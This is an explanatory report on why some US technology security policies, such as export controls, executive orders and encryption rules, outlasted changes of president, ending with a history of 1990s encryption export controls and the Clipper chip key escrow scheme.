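# Which US technology security policies survived changes of president, and why

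## What does it mean for a policy to survive a change of president?

When a new US president takes office at noon on 20 January, the laws, regulations and orders of earlier administrations stay in force until someone with the power to end them does so. Some last for decades under presidents of both parties, and others end that afternoon.

The technology security policies a new president inherits deal with technologies that a rival state or a criminal could use against the country. They cover exports of encryption software, foreign purchases of American firms, the defence of computer networks, space programmes, nuclear weapons and, more recently, AI. Many began as an instruction from a single president, which made them easy to start and would seem to make them easy to end.

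Here, a transition means a handover between presidents of different parties. There have been eight since 1977: Ford to Carter (1977), Carter to Reagan (1981), George H. W. Bush to Clinton (1993), Clinton to George W. Bush (2001), George W. Bush to Obama (2009), Obama to Trump (2017), Trump to Biden (2021) and Biden to Trump (2025). The 1989 handover from Reagan to George H. W. Bush is a weaker test of whether a policy survives, because both were Republicans.

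### Seven instruments, from hardest to easiest to undo

| Instrument | Who can end it | Steps | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress with the president, or Congress alone over a veto | A bill through both houses, normally with 60 Senate votes | Months to years, unless a sunset clause sets a date |
| Rule | The agency that issued it, or Congress | Proposal, public comment, reasoned final rule; or a resolution of disapproval | A year or more; weeks by resolution |
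| Export control rule (a special case) | The Commerce Department, or Congress | Notice to two committees, then publication | Days |
| Executive order | Any president; sometimes Congress | A signature | A day |
| Presidential directive | Any president; sometimes Congress | A signature, possibly in secret | A day |
| Agency directive | The agency's new leadership | A memo or new guidance | Days to weeks |
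| Posture review | The president or the defence secretary | A contrary decision, or a new review | At once to set aside, longer to rewrite |
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | Stop complying | At once |

Statutes head the table because no president can repeal one alone. The hardest step in repeal is the Senate, where 41 senators can normally block a bill by refusing to end debate (a filibuster). A statute can also lose its effect without being repealed. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a rule. According to *Presidential Transitions* (2024), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, such a ban leaves the rule in legal force and lasts only as long as the spending bill that contains it.

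A rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under powers from Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final version, which generally takes effect after at least 30 days. The Act defines rulemaking to include repeal, so an agency must follow the same procedure to scrap a rule. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that the agency must also give reasons that will hold up in court, address earlier factual findings that contradict its new position, and consider people who have relied on the old rule. During Trump's first term, Axios estimated that repealing most rules would take a year or more, plus time for lawsuits.

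Unfinished rules don't have this protection. Incoming presidents of the other party have routinely frozen them in their first days. The 2017 freeze also told agencies to postpone for 60 days any rule that had been published but had not yet taken effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking*. A new administration can simply withdraw a rule that is waiting for publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Since a 2022 appeals court ruling, it can do so only until the rule goes on public inspection, shortly before publication. If an outgoing administration finishes a policy in January, a day or two can decide whether the new one can still withdraw it this way.

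The Act also has exceptions, which the second Trump administration has relied on heavily. An agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", or where a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. It then often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is opened to comments afterwards. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Courts do not always accept the use of these exceptions. In 2026 a federal district court in Washington struck down parts of an immigration appeals rule, noting that the government's reading of the foreign affairs exception would have covered practically any immigration rule. The government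 has appealed. Repealing a rule still usually takes a year, but a president willing to risk losing in court can do it faster, though the repeal may not last.

Export controls make up a large share of technology security policy, but the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Export Controls Act of 2018 from the notice-and-comment and judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act. The president only has to tell one Senate committee and one House committee in advance about any amendment and the reasons for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these rules, routinely uses the exemption. In a 2026 rule, for example, BIS used it to skip the notice, the comments and the delay in taking effect.

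Export rules can be issued and withdrawn quickly, which makes them much closer in durability to executive orders than to other regulations. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, on 29 September 2025 the bureau rescinded a Biden-era rule on exports of civilian firearms, restoring the version from Trump's first term. The same day, it released a rule extending export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, which took effect on publication the next day. BIS (2025) then suspended the ownership rule for a year from 10 November, 41 days after it was published. The same administration issued and suspended that rule, and a successor from the other party would have the same power and more motive to reverse it.

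Executive orders are published, numbered instructions from the president to federal agencies. Presidential directives are their national security counterpart and are often classified. The series takes a new name with each president: National Security Presidential Directive under George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directive under Obama, National Security Presidential Memorandum under Trump. A new name does not end the old directives. In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the two have the same legal effect and that both stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts, unless the document itself sets an end. The order of these two rows in the table therefore reflects a difference in practice, not in legal force. An executive order is public, which makes it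 politically harder to revoke. A president can drop a classified directive without anyone outside noticing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) says that declassification may take decades, if it happens at all.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. Clinton reversed that in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) uses this sequence as its example of how little an order binds the next president. Still, the political scientist Sharece Thrower, in *Trump's executive orders can make change*, lists public opinion, Congress and legal limits as barriers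 to revocation, and notes that drafting an order usually involves long bargaining with the agencies. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, or codify one it likes, after which no later president can undo the policy alone.

Policies ranked below the president's own documents are even easier to undo. An agency directive is a written instruction or piece of guidance from an agency to its staff, other agencies or companies. Unless a statute requires otherwise, the agency can rescind guidance without a public procedure, though directives that carry out a specific statutory duty are harder to drop. A posture review is a Defense Department statement of strategy that guides budgets and planning, and the best known covers nuclear weapons. A new president can depart from a posture review before anyone has written a replacement. A voluntary agreement, such as a company's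 promise to let the government test a product, ranks last in legal protection because no procedure protects it. A company that finds the agreement useful may still keep it going whoever is president.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides one shortcut for repealing rules, and it works best right after a change of president. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, before the rule takes effect. Members can then propose a joint resolution of disapproval. The Act fixes the resolution's wording, so Congress can only strike down the whole rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026), senators cannot filibuster the resolution if the Senate acts within 60 of its session days. During that period,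 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee, debate is limited to ten hours, and a simple majority can pass it. Once the president signs the resolution, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect.

The lookback matters for transitions because it gives a new Congress a full window to review the last rules of the old administration. If Congress adjourns for the year before a rule's 60 days have run, the period starts again in the next session. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* finds the cut-off by counting back 60 Senate session days and 60 House legislative days from the final adjournment and taking the earlier date. For Biden's rules that was 16 August 2024. The date depends on how often Congress meets in the autumn, so an agency that finishes a rule in the summer of an election year cannot be sure whether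 the rule will fall before the cut-off.

Congress has used the Congressional Review Act to overturn 43 rules: one in 2001–02, 16 in 2017–18, three in 2021–22 and 23 in 2025–26. Each of these periods followed a transition that gave the president's party control of both houses. Without that control the Act hardly matters, since a president will veto a resolution against his own agencies' rules. *Rules Took Years to Craft*, by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that opposed the repeals, reports that repealing 15 Obama-era rules took an average of 48 days from start to finish.

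The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) examines the 22 disapprovals of 2025. Thirteen were ordinary lookback cases, and the other nine went further. Six of the nine were federal land plans, one of them from 2022. The land agency had never submitted these plans because it did not regard them as rules. Members of Congress asked GAO for an opinion that they were, and the Senate counted its review period from that opinion. The other three were permissions for California's vehicle emission standards, which Congress struck down although GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had both said they were not rules. Congress could use the same route to strike down old guidance documents. The essay also credits the White House regulatory office under Biden with protecting its most important rules by finishing them before the cut-off. Richard Revesz, a co-author,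 ran that office, so the praise is partly for his own work, but the count supports it. Of more than 100 major rules from the lookback period that were free of court deadlines, Congress struck down two.

All 22 disapprovals under the Congressional Review Act were of rules from environmental, energy, land, financial or tax agencies, and none concerned export controls, foreign investment or cybersecurity. Congress could also use the Act against export rules, since their exemption in the U.S. Code covers the public's right to comment but does not extend to the Act. It may have left them alone because a new administration can withdraw an export rule it dislikes without help from Congress.

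The Congressional Review Act does not cover presidential actions. Unlike the revocation of an order, a disapproval under the Act bars the agency from reissuing the rule, or one "substantially the same", unless a later statute allows it. The bar continues under later presidents, but how strict it is remains unclear. The Act does not define the phrase, and a few agencies have issued similar rules and argued that they were different enough.

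### Text and function

A policy can remain legally in force without being enforced. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licence requirements for exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps to rescind it. Commerce removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 and kept a few parts, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule had stayed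 in the Code of Federal Regulations for eighteen months after Commerce stopped enforcing it. Commerce had the power to withdraw it in days, so the speeds in the table are what the law permits and not a forecast.

Conversely, it is a mistake to assume that a new title means a new policy. This report uses five terms to distinguish these cases, and one hypothetical policy can illustrate them all. Suppose a president signs an order that requires sellers of heavy industrial drones to report each buyer to a Commerce Department office with twelve staff.

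- The next president leaves the order alone and the office goes on collecting reports. The policy is *kept*: text and function are unchanged.
- A third president raises the weight at which a drone counts as heavy from 25 to 50 kilograms. The policy is *amended*: the text is different and the function is intact.
- A fourth revokes the order on the first day, to applause, and six months later signs another that moves the register to Homeland Security and gives it a new name. The policy is *replaced*, because new text does much the same job.
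- A fifth never mentions the register but reassigns the staff and asks Congress for no money. Sellers notice that nobody chases late reports and stop sending them. The policy is *idled*: the text is in force, and the staff, money or enforcement has gone.
- A sixth revokes the order and puts nothing in its place. The policy has *ended*, text and function both.

The first and fourth of these successors look identical in the Federal Register and can be told apart only by their budgets, staff numbers and enforcement records. Whether a policy was replaced or ended is a matter of judgement, especially when there is a gap between the old text and the new one.

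### Four possible predictors

There are four common explanations for why some policies are kept and others ended: Congress wrote the policy into law, an agency has a stake in it, both parties fear the same thing, or it costs business little. Each is plausible but vague enough to fit almost any case after the fact. Turning them into yes/no questions, and answering those as things stood on inauguration day, makes it harder to adjust the explanations to fit the outcome.

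| Predictor | Question | What counts as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Is there a specific statute? | An act of Congress names the policy or orders an agency to carry it out. A broad grant of power that would equally allow the opposite policy does not count. |
| Owning agency | Is there a named agency with its own staff and budget line for the policy? | Both staff and money. A task force of borrowed officials does not count. |
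| Shared threat | Did both parties' platforms or leaders name the threat? | Both named the danger, even if they disagreed about the remedy. |
| Industry cost | Did the main trade groups oppose the policy at the transition? | Public opposition from the principal associations of the companies covered. |

For the first three, a yes should favour survival. For the fourth, a yes should count against it.

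The date matters most for the statute question. Congress tends to codify policies that already have support, so a law passed after the transition may result from the policy's survival but cannot have caused it. The drone register would score no on statute under every president, and yes on agency until the fifth president removed its staff. That loss is the outcome to be explained, so it cannot also count toward the score for that transition.

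The industry question is the crudest of the four. Opposition from trade groups stands in for cost, but it is a poor measure where companies prefer to lobby in private or where the large firms in an association welcome a burden that falls harder on small rivals. But the groups' letters and press statements are dated, so anyone can check whether the opposition came before the new president acted.

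## How often do presidents revoke their predecessors' orders?

Presidents leave most of the executive orders they inherit in force. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) tracked nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those creating medals, about 74% had never been revoked. Since orders normally outlast a transition, an order's survival alone is weak evidence that a statute, an agency or a shared fear protected it.

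Presidents also tend to revoke orders late. Chris Herhalt, who interviewed Sharece Thrower for the Hoover Institution, summarised her findings as an average of five years before a president first amends or supersedes an order and up to thirteen before one revokes it. Much revocation is housekeeping rather than an attack on the other party. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents of the same party as the signer carried out most revocations, and that about 29% of revoked orders were revoked by the president who had signed them.

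### Party, Congress and popularity

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) uses survival analysis to study executive orders from 1937 to 2013. For each year an order has lasted, the model estimates the chance that a president revokes it in that year, and how different circumstances raise or lower that chance. Presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of presidents ideologically far from them. They were less likely to revoke orders that concerned foreign policy, cited a recently passed statute, or were signed while the other party controlled Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower explains the effect of Congress by arguing that conflict between the branches produces better orders with broader agreement behind them.

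Presidents also seem less likely to revoke orders when they are politically weak. In *Between Two Fires*, a follow-up manuscript on 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013, an order's average chance of being revoked in any one year was 1.1%. The odds were 86% lower when the other party controlled Congress than when the president's own party did. They were 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did. Neither condition had a clear effect on amendments, which change less and draw less attention.

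If those estimates are right, an order is at high risk of being revoked when a new president takes over. In seven of the eight handovers between parties since 1977, the new president's party controlled both houses of Congress (the exception was 1981, when Reagan faced a Democratic House), and new presidents tend to be most popular in their first months.

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of control variables, though. Lowande and Poznansky repeated Thrower's analysis and report the results in the supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts*. They found errors in the data, including 65 orders with the wrong revoking president, but correcting these changed little. By adding or dropping controls, however, they could make each of the main effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust.

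One problem is that a survival model treats revocations as separate events, while presidents often revoke orders in bulk. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". *Between Two Fires* uses a different model, but its data are also arranged by order and year, so its large percentages probably deserve the same caution.

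Lowande and Poznansky measured whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance was 11%. It was about 4.5 points higher when the next president came from the other party, though roughly five in six orders still survived that term. Orders issued while one party held both Congress and the White House were also about 3 points more likely to be revoked.

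### Outcomes that a signature cannot undo

Revoking an order does not always undo its effects. Lowande and Poznansky call this "outcome immutability", the source of the term "hard-to-reverse outcome". They counted an order as having a hard-to-reverse outcome if the order itself released something the government could not get back (such as land or secrets), physically moved or altered property, or assigned property or personnel to a specific purpose.

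Executive Order 8578 qualified because it assigned public land to a specific use, setting aside an area near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada for target practice. The government later turned the land over to nuclear weapons testing, but that did not affect the coding, because Lowande and Poznansky judged what an order did, not how likely anyone was to change it later. Executive Order 12803 did not qualify because it set procedures for privatising federal infrastructure but sold no particular road or bridge. Orders that set up a commission or call for recommendations fail for the same reason, even if the recommendations eventually lead to something permanent.

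A search for telltale phrases in the titles was enough to classify 63% of the orders. The two researchers read the rest without knowing the date or the president. They agreed on 88.5% of a test sample of 200 orders that both classified separately.

About 41% of orders had outcomes that were hard to reverse. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others. In the model of revocation during the next presidential term, which controls for the political situation and the type of order, the gap was 6.6 percentage points, large relative to the average revocation rate of 11%. The estimates suggest that hard-to-reverse outcomes protect an order against a president of the other party in particular, but they are too imprecise to settle this. Lowande and Poznansky suggest that revoking a rival's order has symbolic value even when nothing else changes.

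Lowande and Poznansky illustrate this with police equipment. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return certain surplus military gear, including tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers. The police returned it within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up the armoured vehicles in target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the value of controlled equipment in police hands still fell slightly, from $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's term to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018. To get the gear back, the police would have had to pay for shipping a second time and risk another president recalling it. They picked this case because they expected to find the mechanism there, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

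Only about 10% of the 104 technology orders had hard-to-reverse outcomes, compared with 27% in defence and 73% in transportation. The share among all orders has also fallen, from more than half before the early 1950s to about one in five since Reagan. The coding is also debatable for some security tools. The phrase list classes sanctions orders that block a foreigner's property as hard to reverse, although a president can lift sanctions by signing another order. It classes orders that continue export control regulations as reversible.

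### Policies that build their own defenders

A policy can also last because people come to depend on it, which political scientists call policy feedback. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish feedback from hard-to-reverse outcomes using the example of a president who opens an area to offshore drilling. Extracting the oil is a hard-to-reverse outcome, while feedback occurs when the companies that hold the leases fight any attempt to cancel them.

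Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is a standard work on why some reforms last after becoming law. Airline deregulation lasted partly because the airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. The tax reform of 1986 created no similar group of defenders, and Congress gradually restored many of the tax breaks it had removed. By this reasoning, a policy that requires companies to invest in compliance may last longer than one that only asks them to refrain from something.

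A policy with an agency to defend it may still be at risk when the president changes, because the agency itself may not survive. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period, and that political turnover was one of the main causes.

Declassification is a case where an agency and outside supporters worked together. Nixon set up a system to declassify documents automatically after a certain time, and under Carter the government established a permanent office to oversee secrecy. In 1982 Reagan dropped the automatic deadlines. The change drew immediate criticism because journalists and historians had followed the declassification figures the office had published for years. Declassification slowed from about 33 million pages a year under Carter to about 10 million, but never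 stopped. Lowande and Poznansky consider the policy durable. Others might say it was partly idled, since it lost two-thirds of its output. Which view is right depends on how much of a policy has to keep working for it to count as surviving.

Orders may also last longer when agencies are more involved in drafting them. Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist who studied how agencies help draft executive orders, found preliminary evidence of this. Thrower calls for further research, including on whether agencies with more expertise or staff produce more durable orders.

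### What the counts leave out

These rates count only formal revocations, so they can overstate or understate how many policies survived. A president can stop carrying out an order without revoking it, and the order would still count as a survivor, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have while Commerce was not enforcing it. A revocation, meanwhile, may change only a policy's wording. Eisenhower, Carter, Reagan, Clinton and Obama each revoked the previous rules on classified information early in office and issued their own. These appear in the data as five revocations, but in this report's terms each was a replacement. The rates also leave out smaller changes. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents altered half of all orders in some way between 1949 and 2013 but revoked only 31%.

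Many of the orders are also routine. Even with ceremonial orders excluded, the data include changes to the courts-martial manual and delegations of reporting duties to cabinet secretaries, which few successors would bother to revoke. So the survival rate for contested policies is presumably lower than 74%. Routine orders probably don't explain the gap between orders with and without hard-to-reverse outcomes, though, because the hard-to-reverse ones were rated more significant on average in an independent rating of 3,512 orders.

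These figures leave out presidential directives, which is the most important omission for technology security. Directives are often secret, and nobody outside the government knows how many exist or how many a new president has dropped. The rates are a rough benchmark for the orders discussed later, but they don't directly measure how often presidents drop nuclear or cyber directives.

### The rescissions of 2021 and 2025

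New presidents used to revoke few orders in their first weeks. According to the Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power*, James Pfiffner and Josh Lee counted reversals in new presidents' first 30 days and found that nine presidents had reversed three orders or fewer. Obama reversed the most, with eight. First-year totals were somewhat higher, but George W. Bush's 25 revocations in 2001 equaled only about 7% of the 364 orders Clinton had signed.

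Biden moved faster in 2021, although the sources disagree on how fast. Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024) reports that he signed 42 orders in his first 100 days, 21 of them aimed at revoking Trump's actions. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* says he revoked 42 of Trump's orders in the same period. Lawfare may have confused orders signed with orders revoked, but both figures could be right because one order can revoke several. By January 2025, presidents had revoked 72 of the 220 orders from Trump's first term, or 33%.

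In his first weeks in office in 2025, Trump revoked far more of his predecessor's orders than Biden had in his. On 20 January he signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 67 of Biden's orders by Lawfare's count. In the March follow-up, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump gave the January total as 78, which includes memoranda. After a year, The Washington Times (2026) counted 104 of Biden's 162 orders as revoked, or 64%.

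| New president | Period | Predecessor's orders revoked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 2001 | 25 | *Between Two Fires* |
| Obama | 2009 | 9 | *Between Two Fires* |
| Trump | 2017 | 11 | *Between Two Fires* |
| Biden | First 100 days, 2021 | 42 (disputed) | Lawfare |
| Trump | January and February 2025 | 91 | Lawfare |
| Trump | First year of second term | 104 | The Washington Times |

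Historically, an average of 11% of orders were revoked in the next term, or around 15% after a change of party. Trump revoked about four times that share of Biden's orders in a quarter of the time. The older figures therefore understate the risk to an order signed today, and the 2021 numbers suggest that the change began before 2025. The falling share of hard-to-reverse outcomes may be part of the reason, but Lowande and Poznansky's estimates are too small to explain a jump this large.

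Some of the 2025 revocations had little practical effect. The January list included Biden's 2022 measures to release oil from the national reserve and to relieve a shortage of infant formula, which had already served their purpose. Other revocations ended long-standing policies. According to Brookings' *An executive order explainer*, a 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors remained in force under every president, including Trump in his first term, until he revoked it in 2025.

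The total may be even higher. In November 2025 Trump declared on social media that he was cancelling every Biden document signed by autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. He said this covered about 92% of Biden's documents, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump declares all orders signed by autopen under Biden ‘terminated’*. The legal effect of such a post is uncertain, and the Washington Times tally is too low to have included these cancellations.

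A successor from the other party would also have more orders to revoke. Pew Research Center (2025) calculated that at his current pace Trump could issue far more orders in his second term than most recent presidents have in four years. The rescissions so far have mostly targeted diversity programmes, climate, labour and foreign engagement, but the January 2025 list also included Biden's 2023 order on AI, so a security purpose was not enough to protect an order.

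## Why did encryption export rules last while key escrow failed?

In the 1990s the US government tried two ways to stop strong encryption from defeating its wiretaps. One was to restrict the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. The other, key escrow, was to store a copy of each encryption key where police and intelligence agencies could get it with legal authority. The export rules, though much reduced, have survived all five changes of president since 2000. Key escrow survived one, in 1993, when President Clinton adopted it, but he abandoned it in 1998.

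### A weapon measured in bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For centuries, mostly governments and armies used it, so the US government regulated it as a military technology. In the early 1990s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, still relied on 40-year-old regulations that defined cryptography as a weapon, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Most encryption products were on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the Arms Export Control Act. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a State Department official's explanation for the controls. He said good encryption would help foreign targets keep information from the United States, and that armies, terrorists and drug smugglers all had uses for it.

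The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Manufacturers could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for export, but many made only the weak one, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin's study based on interviews with people who fought over the policy.

Officials judged encryption strength largely by the length of the key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys and 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible 56-bit keys, which is 65,536 times as many. An attacker who finds no flaw in the cipher can still try the keys one by one, and on average will find the right one halfway through.

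In June 1997 the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told a House committee that a $3 million supercomputer would need 7,000 years to read one message with a 64-bit key. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tested such claims by building a machine to attack DES, the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard that the government had approved in the late 1970s. The machine cost less than $250,000. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it found the key to a test message in 56 hours, after trying 24.8% of the possibilities. By then it was trying 92.6 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

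| Key length | Where it mattered | Every key | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export limit from 1992 | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | Crowell's example | 6.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | About 410,000 years | About 207,000 years |

### From the 40-bit deal to the Clipper chip

The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 bargain between the NSA and the Software Publishers Association, the industry's main trade group. The State Department would let companies export mass-market programs that used the commercial ciphers RC2 or RC4 with keys of up to 40 bits. One critic complained at the time of "a false sense of security", Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*.

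Key escrow grew out of the same worry about wiretaps, and most of the work on it was done before Clinton took office. The NSA began designing the cipher in 1985 and finished evaluating it in 1990. In mid-1992 AT&T finished testing a portable device that encrypted telephone calls with DES and cost about half as much as similar equipment. The Justice Department had asked the NSA for an alternative that police could still decode. In November 1992 Attorney General William Barr recused himself and left the matter to FBI director William Sessions. FBI officials briefed the new White House staff on 26 January 1993, six days after the inauguration. Two weeks later Sessions (1993) sent them a full description of the scheme, with a plan to buy 9,000 AT&T devices for about $9 million. Clinton signed a directive adopting the scheme on 15 April.

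The factory gave each Clipper chip an identification number and its own 80-bit key, and two custodians each kept half of that key. When two callers switched to secure mode, their devices created a new key for the call. Each chip then sent its identification number down the line, along with the call's key encrypted under the chip's own key. Police with a court order for a wiretap could read the number, present their authority to both custodians and combine the two halves into the chip's key. They could then decrypt the call's key and listen in real time.

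The directive set out in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) gave the government little power to make anyone use the chip. The attorney general was to "request" that manufacturers install it, the Commerce Department was to write a standard for federal purchases, and a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets was to pay for the first devices. When the administration announced the scheme, it had not yet chosen who would hold the keys. The question-and-answer sheet issued with the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) included a question about how Clinton's encryption policy would differ from Bush's. In reply, officials promised to work with industry and privacy groups but named no difference in substance.

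In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, published a flaw in the Clipper chip that he says made it useless for its purpose. Meeks (1994) reported in *Jacking in from the "Where's Middle Ground?" Port* that the administration backed away from a single government standard that July, after a campaign by software companies.

### Commerce takes over, and the price of 56 bits

The administration kept the idea of key escrow but proposed in July 1996 that trusted private companies hold the keys, and it renamed the policy key recovery. In October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Companies would have to show progress every six months, and after the two years any exports above 40 bits would need key recovery.

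Clinton supplied the legal machinery on 15 November 1996 with Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). It moved civilian encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export regulations. That sounds like a loosening, and it was partly meant as one, but Clinton attached conditions that kept the security agencies in charge of the details:

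- Commerce did not have to relax a control because foreign firms sold comparable products, although the export statute normally made foreign availability a consideration.
- The Justice Department gained a vote on the interagency committees that settled disputed licences.
- Commerce could use the controls to promote key recovery.

Clinton also protected the arrangement against Congress in a memorandum issued with the order. If a new export statute made adequate controls impossible, encryption would go back on the Munitions List where the law allowed. The Bureau of Export Administration's (now BIS) *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order and Gore's trade into force on 30 December.

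Eleven firms, including Apple, IBM and the cryptography company RSA, formed a key recovery alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is hard to say how many of them sincerely supported key recovery. A year after the alliance formed, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives.

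Other governments did not follow either. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in a May 1997 policy paper, and the European Commission rejected it outright that October. Without their support, American companies would have been selling foreign customers products that the US government could decrypt, while competitors offered products without that drawback.

Members of Congress pressed the administration from both sides, but their bills to free encryption exports or to restrict encryption all failed. In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell proposed relaxing the export controls, and the House Intelligence Committee deleted the proposal after heavy NSA lobbying, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. A 1996 National Research Council study ordered by Congress recommended that the government progressively relax the controls but not eliminate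 them, which is roughly what happened.

On 16 September 1998 the administration dropped the condition. The Bureau of Export Administration issued the new rule on 31 December. Exporters no longer had to submit key recovery plans, undergo six-month reviews or name an agent to hold keys. Companies could export 56-bit products after one technical review. Several groups of customers, such as insurers and online merchants, could buy products of any key length, with or without key recovery.

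### Bernstein and the rule of January 2000

By then the remaining controls were also being challenged in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and the department replied that Snuffle was a munition. At first it also required a licence for his academic paper on the method. Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the human-readable text of a program, is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning they required official permission before publication. Commerce became the defendant after Clinton transferred the controls to it, and Patel ruled against the new regulations too in 1997.

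A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Patel by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on grounds as broad as "national security and foreign policy interests", that no deadline applied once a case reached the president, and that no court could review the final decision. On 30 September the full court withdrew that opinion so that it could rehear the case, according to its order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). Two weeks earlier the White House had announced that it would lift most of the controls. The appeals ruling therefore set no lasting precedent, and Patel's 1997 decision remains the leading case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*.

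The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. It was based on three principles: a technical review before sale, streamlined reports after export, and a government check on sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. Companies could export products of any key length to any non-government customer once the review was done, or after 30 days if they heard nothing. Retail products could go to governments as well. Anyone could post open-source encryption code on the internet after emailing the bureau its location. The ban on exports to seven countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism stayed in place.

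The source code provision addresses Bernstein's complaint so directly that his lawsuit probably helped shape it. It is more doubtful that the lawsuit had much to do with the end of key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's interagency committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that his group never treated the court cases as a significant factor in the papers it sent to senior officials.

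### The settlement under later presidents

George W. Bush inherited the rule a year after it took effect, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave him a strong motive to tighten it. Blaze notes in *Encrypting history at the NSA* that the Bush administration never seriously tried to tighten it. In June 2002 the administration allowed exports of mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits after a 30-day review and required no reports afterwards, and it loosened the rules again in 2004. The regulations rested on emergency powers for most of this period, because the export control statute had lapsed in 2001 and Congress did not replace it until 2018.

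Obama's administration changed the procedure twice. In 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* replaced the 30-day wait for less sensitive products with a company registration and an annual report. In 2016, the administration dropped the registration. Trump's first administration left this structure alone. In March 2021, Biden's administration cut the reporting on some mass-market products and the email notice for most published source code.

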